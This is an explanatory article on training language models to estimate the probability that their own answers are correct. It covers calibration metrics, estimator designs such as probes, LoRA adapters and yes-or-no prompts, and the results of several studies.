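# Training language models to estimate whether their own answers are correct

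## What a learned correctness estimate is and how it is scored

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so the wording gives a reader little help in telling them apart. One remedy is a learned correctness estimate, a number from 0 to 1, usually labelled P(correct), that should equal the probability that a given answer is right. A small trained component, the estimator, computes this number from the question and the model's answer. If the question is who the third president of the United States was, a good estimator returns a value near 1 for "Thomas Jefferson" and a value near 0 for "James Monroe".

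The estimator learns from graded answers, each consisting of a question, the model's answer, and a label of correct or incorrect. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as binary classification on such data. It covers only questions of fact, because much of what people ask language models to write has no correct version to grade against.

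A user can also get a confidence estimate by asking the model to state a percentage, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Repeated sampling takes more computation than a learned estimator, which scores the existing answer. The sampling baseline that Kapoor and colleagues tested draws ten answers per question and then needs another model to compare them.

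### Tokens, hidden states and heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. At each step, it passes the text through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two small models used in much of the early work, each have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

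Layers also contain attention heads. For each token, an attention head computes attention weights, which are the shares it draws from each of the tokens before it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, count hidden states and attention weights as the main internal signals that researchers use to try to estimate how reliable an answer is.

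The word "head" has a second, unrelated use. An uncertainty head is a small trainable module attached to a language model. It takes the model's hidden states or attention weights as input and outputs either a correctness estimate or its complement, the probability of error. The model is frozen if training changes only the head and not the model's own weights. Training can also change the model's computation, commonly through a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices that can be switched off.

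### Why the probability of the text is a poor guide

Since a language model computes probabilities anyway, it may seem unnecessary to train anything. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and the product is the probability of the whole text:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, \mathbf{x})$$

where **x** is the question, **y** the answer and *L* the answer's length in tokens. In an open-ended answer, which the model words freely, this is the probability of one exact string. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, drew the distinction between uncertainty over tokens and uncertainty over the claim that the tokens express. A claim that allows many paraphrases can have a low probability in each of them.

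Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on answers that mean George Washington, spread evenly over five wordings, and the remaining 20% on a single wording of a wrong answer. Each correct wording then gets 16%, so the wrong answer is the most probable text. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) lists this effect among the reasons models produce false statements.

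An answer's length also distorts its probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even if the longer answer is no more doubtful. Azaria and Mitchell measured this distortion in OPT-6.7b. The model gave the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 400,000 times higher. Their trained classifier scored the true sentence at 0.90 and the false one at 0.03.

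The usual way to correct for length is to use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is 1.11 for both the ten-token and the twenty-token answer above. Perplexity does not correct for differences in wording, however. Kapoor and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, after removing the answer options so that models had to write their answers out. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers. Across the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models and Mistral 7B, perplexity generally failed to predict which answers were correct, and it was no more informative for the more capable models.

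When a multiple-choice question is asked with its options left in, each option has a one-token letter, and the model's probabilities over the letters form a distribution over the possible answers. All the letters are the same length, and no option has a paraphrase competing with it. Kapoor and colleagues note that adding a synonym of an existing option would bring back the paraphrase problem, since a model should split its probability between the two. In their tests, the probability of the top letter separated right from wrong answers well, and did so better in stronger models.

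*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest models give well-calibrated probabilities over lettered options. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, even at 52 billion parameters. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by ranking the options against each other, but with "none of the above" it has to judge each option by itself, as it does with a free-form answer.

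### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Of the answers that a calibrated estimator puts at 70%, 70% are correct, and the same holds at every other level. If $\hat p$ is the estimate, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test can check this at every value of *p*, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

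$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{|b_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(b_j) - \text{acc}(b_j)\,\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B* the number of bins, and $|b_j|$ the number of answers in bin *j*. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an estimator gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are correct. It gives another five a confidence of 0.4, and two of them are correct. In the first bin, accuracy is 0.6, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. In the second bin, accuracy is 0.4, so the gap is 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

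The choice of bins affects ECE, because overconfident and underconfident estimates in the same bin cancel out. Kapoor and colleagues use equally spaced bins, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a standard reference, uses 15 bins. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

A more serious weakness is that an estimator can reach a perfect ECE without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Five of the ten answers above are correct. An estimator that always returns 0.5 fills one bin, with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so its ECE is 0. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that always outputting the model's overall accuracy gives zero calibration error. They add that calibration holds only relative to a set of questions.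 On the five wrong answers alone, the constant estimator has an ECE of 0.5, and any division of a benchmark by topic or difficulty can reveal calibration errors that don't appear in the overall ECE.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The constant estimator fails at discrimination, which is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

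The five correct and five incorrect answers form 25 correct-incorrect pairs. The correct answer has the higher score, 0.9 against 0.4, in nine pairs. The scores are equal in twelve pairs, and the order is reversed in four. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. The constant estimator gives every pair a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 preserves that order, so the AUROC remains 0.60 while the ECE drops to 0. Temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction fitted on held-out answers, also changes the probabilities without reordering them, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

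The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better.

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.4 for five | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.285 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 for five answers, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

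The overconfident estimator has a worse Brier score than the constant estimator, even though its estimates carry information about correctness. Changing its 0.9 estimates to 0.6 makes its score better than the constant's. This can't be seen from AUROC or ECE alone, which is why papers in this field normally report both.

When one kind of case is rare, AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in use. For example, a detector may need to find the two or three false claims among fifty in a long answer. Here, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a claim raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes.

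Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases. If false claims are the positive class, a PR-AUC of 0.30 is strong when 5% of claims are false and very bad when half are. PR-AUC also depends on which class counts as positive. Kang and colleagues use it to measure how well a method ranks correct answers first, while a detector of false claims treats the false ones as positive, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

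Some papers instead report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags, say, 10% of the true claims, and report the share of false claims it catches. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the detector's recall is 0.7 at that setting, it flags 35 false claims and 95 true ones, so roughly one flag in four is correct.

### Origins, 2022 to 2023

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answer to an arithmetic question. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The confidence in each example was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so if GPT-3 solved 20% of a certain kind of multiplication, every answer of that kind was labeled 20%. Lin and colleagues concede that some of these labels are odd. For instance, 10 × 10 = 100 gets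 a low confidence because most products of two-digit numbers were hard for GPT-3.

GPT-3 was trained on addition and subtraction and tested on other problems. On questions with several correct answers, its written confidences had a Brier score of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 34.1 for a constant confidence fitted on the training problems. On multiplication and division they scored 15.5 and the constant 15.3, so the training gave no improvement over the constant there. In a second variant, which is closer to later estimators, GPT-3 was trained to put a probability on the word "True" after each answer, and the label was whether that particular answer was correct. This variant did better on multiplication and division, at 11.7, but hardly beat the constant on the questions with several answers.

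In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues showed that prompting could get a model to estimate, to some extent, whether its own answers were correct. They sampled an answer from a model, put it into a prompt that asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of the "True" option as the confidence, which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers.

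Kadavath and colleagues also trained a value head to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. For each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers and counted how many were correct. The head reads the last token of the question and predicts that share. Its output, called P(IK) for "I know", is about the question and not any particular answer. The training adjusted all of the model's weights along with the head. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864, but they caution that a model trained this way could be learning how hard a question is in general, not whether it knows the answer itself.

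Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict whether a sentence is true from a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model itself. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, ran each through OPT-6.7b or LLaMA2-7b, and stored the hidden states of one layer. They always tested the network on a topic excluded from its training. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing and 54% for prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples.

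The classifier read free-standing statements rather than answers to questions, and it did worse on text the model itself had written. On 245 sentences by OPT-6.7b, accuracy was at most 64% with the natural cut-off of 0.5, although the AUROC reached 0.76. The classifier was scoring too many sentences as true. When Azaria and Mitchell chose the cut-off on a held-out part of the sentences, it was near 0.88 and accuracy rose to 71%, so much of the problem was calibration. Levinstein and Herrmann had also shown, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports, that the classifier did not generalize to negated sentences when trained only on affirmative ones.

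*LUMOS* (2026) still uses this design, choosing the layer by its AUROC on held-out data. Kang and colleagues compared the trained classifier with P(True) on a newer model, LLaMA-3 8B. The classifier had a higher AUROC on trivia questions (0.850 against 0.727) and school mathematics (0.815 against 0.654), but a slightly lower one on long biographies, which contain many facts (0.651 against 0.670).

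Untrained signals remain unreliable in more capable models too. Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on 1,500 short factual questions. Both its stated percentages and its true-or-false probabilities clustered near certainty whether or not the answers were correct, with AUROCs below 0.60. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with each other had a much higher AUROC, 0.825, but required generating all 16 answers.

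Kapoor and colleagues built on both lines of work. One of their estimators follows Azaria and Mitchell in training a small network on the last-layer hidden states of a frozen model, but it takes a question and a proposed answer together. For another, they kept the form of Kadavath and colleagues' prompt, which offers a choice between "no" and "yes", and trained the model to choose correctly.

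## Training the estimator on graded answers, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues first have a model answer a set of questions. They then grade its answers, train the estimator on the grades, and rescale the estimator's output using graded answers that they kept out of training.

### Collecting and grading the answers

The model answers each question by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, which gives exactly one answer per question. A few worked examples in the prompt show it the expected format. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied much the same procedure to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, but added three randomly sampled answers to each greedy one, producing 8,000 examples from 2,000 trivia questions. Because the same question can then appear with both right and wrong answers,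 an estimator can't classify all the examples correctly from the question alone.

Grading is easy for multiple-choice questions, where a program compares the model's letter with the answer key. Free-form answers are harder. The simplest check is whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the model's text. This check rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and it accepts an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is right. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a question about moving quickly on foot, whose answer is "run", where the check would also accept "A bank run".

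The grader was therefore GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, which is presented as a student's submission. The grader must reply yes or no, and is told to ignore small differences in formatting but to fail a student who offers two different answers.

To check this grader, they had the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B answer questions from five MMLU subjects with the options removed. Some of the authors graded the answers by hand, and the three automatic methods graded the same answers. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy as graded by each method and as graded by hand.

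| Grading method | World religions | Philosophy | Anatomy | Chemistry | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| Substring match | 21.6 | 22.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 was closer to the human graders on average, but Kapoor and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was faster and cheaper. Results varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo was further from the human graders than the substring check was in anatomy and mathematics, and GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points in philosophy. These gaps compare overall accuracies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A grader that wrongly passes ten answers and wrongly fails ten others has a gap of zero. The gap is therefore a minimum for the share of wrong labels, so on average at least 9 in 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed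 from the human ones.

These grading mistakes carry over into the estimator because it learns to predict the grade. Suppose a grader fails one correct answer in five and never passes a wrong one. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct then has a 72% chance of being labelled "correct", so a perfectly trained estimator will output 0.72. Rescaling on held-out answers doesn't help if the same grader labelled them, and the ECE on those answers will be misleadingly low.

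Terven and colleagues found one-sided errors of this kind. They graded by exact match against a list of accepted answers, then reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing each label and one person checking it. The review judged 104 responses correct, of which exact matching had rejected 40. It judged none of the responses that exact matching had accepted to be wrong. The reviewers picked the 150 to cover different kinds of case, so the sample shows the direction of the error but not its overall rate.

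### Three designs

Kapoor and colleagues compare three forms of estimator, which differ in how much of the model the training can reach.

Probe is a small network that takes the last-layer hidden state of a frozen model as input. Because the model is frozen, its answers don't change, but the network can only use information that is already in that hidden state and that a small network can extract.

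The last layer is also not necessarily the best one to use. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fitted linear classifiers to the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Using the hidden states at the last token of the answer, the classifiers reached an AUROC on held-out trivia questions of 0.619 for the first layer, 0.837 for a middle layer and 0.805 for the last.

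The design called LoRA uses the same small network but also trains adapters inside the model. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced for fine-tuning large models cheaply. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several large weight matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

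where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter counts.

With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, the matrix $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to eight, and $B$ expands those eight back to 4,096, so the adapter's entire contribution depends on those eight numbers. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the number of trained parameters as $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$, which here is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The full matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, 256 times as many. LLaMA2-7b has four such matrices in the attention part of each of its 32 layers. Adapting all of them would take about 8.4 million trained parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model.

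Adapters change the hidden states, so training can bring information about correctness into the last layer that the original model doesn't put there. They also change the next-token probabilities, so the adapted model might write different answers. Kapoor and colleagues therefore use the original model to answer and the adapted one to score, and they add a term to the training loss that keeps the adapted model's behaviour close to the original's. Scoring needs a separate pass over the question and answer with the adapters switched on.

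The last design, LoRA + Prompt, keeps the adapters and drops the small network. After the question and the answer, the prompt asks whether the answer is correct and offers two choices, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The model gives each choice a logit, the raw score that it would normally convert into a token probability. If $z_{\text{i}}$ and $z_{\text{ii}}$ are the two logits, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ii}}}}{e^{z_{\text{i}}} + e^{z_{\text{ii}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{ii}} - z_{\text{i}})}}$$

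so only the gap between the logits matters. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value near 1.

This design has a better starting point than the other two. Training begins with $B$ set to zero, so the adapter has no effect at first and the estimator gives the original model's response to the yes-or-no question. It therefore starts with any ability the model already has to judge correctness this way, whereas a new network has to learn to do so from random weights. LoRA + Prompt did best in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, and its lead over Probe was largest on free-form answers.

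A control by Terven and colleagues helps explain why changing the model matters. Their estimator follows the LoRA + Prompt design, with "True" and "False" as the choices, and training raised its AUROC on new trivia questions from 0.779 to 0.852. They also used the same 8,000 labels to fit a logistic regression on the untrained model's logit gap, without an adapter. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because rescaling a score keeps the answers in the same order, so the adapter's improvement came from computing a new score.

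### The loss

All three designs output a probability and learn from yes-or-no labels, so binary cross-entropy is the natural loss. If $c_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct and 0 when it is not, and $p_i$ is the estimate, the loss over $N$ answers is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\Bigr]$$

For each answer, only one of the two terms is non-zero. A correct answer with an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum. A wrong answer adds more the higher its estimate is, with 2.30 at 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99.

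The loss also rewards calibration. Suppose ten answers look the same to the estimator, so it must give them all the same value, and seven of them are correct. The average loss is 0.76 if that value is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 0.61 if it is 0.7. In general, if a share $q$ of such answers is correct and the estimator gives them the value $p$, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero shows that the loss is lowest at $p = q$.

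The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit gap is $p - c$, so a correct answer with an estimate of 0.95 pushes the gap up with strength 0.05, while a wrong answer with the same estimate pushes it down with strength 0.95. A training set without wrong answers therefore only pushes the gap up, and this is the main way such training fails.

### The recipe

Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 training examples from 16 public datasets, including ones on school science, reading comprehension, common sense and mathematical word problems. MMLU, their main test, is not one of the 16. The table compares their choices with those of Terven and colleagues.

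| Setting | Kapoor and colleagues | Terven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and their chat versions | Qwen3-14B |
| Graded answers for training | about 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Graded answers for rescaling | 2,000 | 500 |
| Adapter rank *r* | 8 | 16 |
| Adapter scale *α* | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers per training step | 32 | 16 |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 500 |

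Kapoor and colleagues trained their estimators for 10,000 steps with 32 answers per step. That is 320,000 answers counting repeats, or about sixteen passes over each example, whereas Terven and colleagues made a single pass. Over sixteen passes an estimator can memorise individual examples. One precaution is dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the adapter's inputs at each step. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises over the first 1,000 steps and then falls gradually.

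Kapoor and colleagues report that a run takes one to three GPU-days on four NVIDIA RTX 8000 cards with 48 GB of memory each. They stored the weights in 8-bit form to save memory. Terven and colleagues report 1.9 hours for three runs on one NVIDIA GB10 machine. The models and data differ too much to compare quality per hour, but training clearly takes too little compute to keep anyone from building an estimator. Graded answers are usually more expensive than training, at least where grading needs an expert.

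### Rescaling on held-out answers

After training, the estimates are often too extreme. The remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number $T$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{ii}} - z_{\text{i}})/T}}$$

Without scaling, an answer with a logit gap of 3 gets an estimate of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.95. With $T = 2$, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the estimate falls to 0.82. The estimate for an answer with a gap of −3 rises from 0.05 to 0.18, and a gap of 0 still gives 0.5. A temperature above 1 moves estimates toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. If 82 of every 100 held-out answers with a gap of 3 are correct, a temperature of 2 is right for them.

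The temperature needs to be fitted on answers that the estimator didn't train on. The estimator may have memorised many of its training labels, so its extreme values would look justified on those examples and the fitted temperature would be too low.

A single temperature cannot correct an estimator that is biased toward yes or no. If a model says yes to nearly everything, most gaps are positive, and dividing them by a positive number leaves them positive. Terven and colleagues therefore fit two numbers, one that multiplies the gap and one that shifts it. On trivia questions, this improved the Brier score of the untrained yes-or-no estimate from 0.314, which is worse than always answering 0.5, to 0.189. Their trained estimator improved only from 0.161 to 0.154, but it was still better than the rescaled untrained one.

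### How training goes wrong

The estimator can overfit. In *AdUE*, Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) froze models already fine-tuned with LoRA to classify text, then trained an uncertainty head with binary cross-entropy to predict the probability of error. Naive training often did worse than a baseline that needs no training, one minus the probability of the model's top category. They attribute this to the size of the head, which can have far more parameters than there are training examples.

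They solved this by copying the weights of the model's own classifier into the head at the start and adding two penalties, one for moving away from those weights and one for moving away from the baseline score. In a comparison of six variants, the full method had an average rank of 2.3. Removing one or both penalties worsened the average to between 2.75 and 2.95, and keeping the penalties but starting from random weights worsened it to 4.75. The starting point evidently mattered more than the penalties, which is consistent with the advantage LoRA + Prompt gets from starting with a working question. The gains over the baseline were small, though, and the experiments cover only text classification. LLaMA-2-7b's AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.884 on sorting newsgroup posts and stayed at 0.778 on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

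The other danger is a poor choice of examples, as Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows. Cacioli wanted to teach the model to state its confidence as a percentage after its answer, as Lin and colleagues had done with GPT-3. Before this training, the model's stated confidence was nearly useless. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions while getting 57.2% of them right, and its AUROC was 0.554.

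For training, Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each and set the confidence target by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training text for each question was the model's most frequent answer followed by the target. Cacioli had filed the plan in advance, including the rule for judging success. Under the plan, a question was kept only if the model's most frequent answer was correct, because training on wrong answers might teach the model to give them.

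But the filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, and with them nearly all the low targets. The model had answered 963 questions correctly in all ten attempts, 729 in none, and 308 in some. None of the 729 passed the filter. All 963 did, each with a target of 95%, and they made up 87% of the remaining 1,107 examples. The model could therefore reach a low loss by writing 95% for every question, and it came close to doing so. The share of answers with near-maximum confidence rose to 98.4%, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. Under the rule in the plan, the result was "Stop".

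Cacioli then put the 893 questions back, kept every other setting, and trained again. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same questions and answers but randomly shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so the model had learned something from the link between question and target, not just to write a percentage. This second run was not part of the filed plan and used only one model and one random seed, so it needs replication. The explanation for the first failure is better supported, since it follows from the distribution of the targets.

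| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions | Near-maximum confidence | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.7% | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Trained with the filter (1,107 examples) | 98.4% | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Trained on all 2,000 examples | 49.8% | 0.774 | 49.7% |

Even the successful version almost always gave one of two estimates, 5% (on 494 questions) or 95% (on 498), which mirrors the two large groups in the training targets. Answers given 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were correct 77.1% of the time, so both values are too extreme. Cacioli did not rescale them, but temperature scaling corrects this kind of error. A temperature of 2.4 would turn 95% into 77% and 5% into 23%.

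The fall in accuracy is harder to fix. Teaching the model to write wrong answers can't be the whole cause, because accuracy fell by about as much with the filter, which left only correct answers in the training data. On MMLU questions, which were not in the training data, accuracy instead rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but Cacioli lists the trained model's different answer format among the possible causes. The same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so training one also affects the other. The linear classifier on the middle layer of the unmodified model had an AUROC of 0.837, higher than that of the trained model's stated percentages, and using it doesn't change the model's answers.

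Cacioli also compares the trained model with the count of correct answers among the ten samples, which has an AUROC of 0.999. That figure is not a realistic target, because counting correct answers requires the answer key, which would make an estimator unnecessary.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, ran into the same lopsided targets on a larger scale and used a formula designed to deal with them. They sampled 50 answers from Qwen3-8B for each of about 37,000 mathematics questions. Each answer's target is the average of its own label (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 answers that were correct. If 60% of the answers to a question are correct, a correct one gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The average target over the 50 answers is then 0.6, which matches the share that were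 correct, while correct answers still get higher targets than wrong ones.

Because many questions are always or never solved, 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. They kept the wrong answers, but on those they trained only the tokens that state the confidence, so the model learns to write a low number after a bad solution without learning to write the solution. Accuracy on mathematics fell only from 59.3% to 58.5%, whereas it dropped more than seven points in Cacioli's runs, although the models and tasks are different.

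On mathematics, the training cut the ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. On eight benchmarks of general questions and reasoning, the ECE also fell, from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC dropped from 0.657 to 0.612. On these benchmarks, the model's stated confidence came closer to its true accuracy but became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues recommend this training mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer with a confidence and receives a reward that depends on both. Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem of missing low values, since it can only reinforce numbers that the model actually writes. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward, the gradient for that value's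 logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A confidence value that the model almost never states gets almost no update, even if it would earn the highest reward. In three untrained models, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Starting the reinforcement learning from the model trained on balanced targets, instead of the untrained one, lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 for one widely used reward. On the general questions, the supervised stage lowered the AUROC, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.713, higher than it was before either stage.

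## How much calibration improves and how many graded answers it takes

Kapoor and colleagues compared their three designs on MMLU with confidence signals that need no training. The six models, all released in 2023, were the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered the questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Judging by the paper's charts, accuracy on the open-ended questions was roughly 35 to 50%, so there were many wrong answers for an estimator to detect.

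### Trained estimators against untrained signals

The untrained baselines were perplexity, the true-or-false question, stated confidence and ten-sample agreement. For stated confidence, the prompt tells the model to reply with only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and a reply without a readable number counts as 0.5. For ten-sample agreement, the estimate is the length-corrected probability of the sampled answers that match the original, divided by the total for all ten. Counting the matching answers instead gave very similar scores.

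Training improved both calibration and discrimination in both formats. Kapoor and colleagues present the comparison in a bar chart without printed values, which shows how the methods rank but not the exact margins. Among the baselines, ten-sample agreement could be well calibrated but was very weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence separated them about as well as the weaker trained designs did, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

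The weak result for ten-sample agreement may not hold for other models or settings. The estimate depends on how randomly the model samples, and Kapoor and colleagues chose the level of randomness arbitrarily because searching for a better one would have taken too much computation. On a newer reasoning model, Matta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.825 from the agreement among 16 samples.

Probe, the small network on the last layer of a frozen model, beat the baselines on multiple choice but not on open-ended answers, where good results needed both adapters inside the model and the yes-or-no prompt. Probe may be weak partly because it reads only the last layer, since Cacioli got a higher AUROC from a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B than from its last one. A more complex network is less likely to help. In an experiment described in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026),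 non-linear networks did no better than linear classifiers fitted separately at each layer.

The 2024 paper reports one pair of averages over the six models, from a test of the penalty that keeps the adapted model close to the original. With the penalty, the ECE was 10.8% and the AUROC 71.6%. Without it, the ECE was 29.9% and the AUROC 70.2%. Kapoor and colleagues do not name the question set for these figures, so the figures can't be matched to either format. An estimate with an AUROC at this level is useful for sorting many answers but is weak evidence about any single one.

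The same group reported more results in an earlier workshop paper, *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B to answer questions, then trained an adapter on the yes-or-no prompt. The table gives the ECE of this estimator and several alternatives on multiple-choice MMLU.

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling fitted on other datasets | 31.0% |
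| Correction from questions with the content blanked out | 29.9% |
| Probability of the most likely answer option | 22.8% |
| Linear classifier on frozen last-layer features | 20.3% |
| Yes-or-no question, no training | 15.3% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on MMLU questions | 12.5% |
| Yes-or-no question, trained adapter | 12.1% |

Adapter training lowered the ECE of the yes-or-no question by about a fifth, from 15.3% to 12.1%. It improved the judgements themselves more clearly, raising the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no verdicts on its own answers from 53.0% to 64.0%. The untrained verdicts were barely better than always replying "no", which would have been right 50.7% of the time because the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly.

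Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, came close to the adapter's ECE when fitted on MMLU questions, but gave the worst result in the table when fitted on other datasets. The adapter reached an ECE of 12.1% without training on any MMLU questions. Someone who already has graded answers to the exact kind of question they care about could therefore get most of the gain in ECE from temperature scaling alone. The table doesn't include AUROC, so it's unclear from the table whether temperature scaling would also help separate right answers from wrong ones.

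The linear classifier did worse here than the untrained yes-or-no question, whereas in the later paper a small network trained on frozen features beat the baselines on multiple choice. The later experiment also rescaled the output on held-out answers and averaged over six models. Neither paper tests these differences separately.

More conservative probabilities, like a constant estimate, can lower ECE without improving discrimination. In *Calibration-Tuning*'s open-ended test of the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B, calibration improved on all but one of the 57 subjects. But Kapoor and colleagues concede that in some subjects the tuned model still judged its answers poorly, and that calibration improved there because its probabilities had become more conservative.

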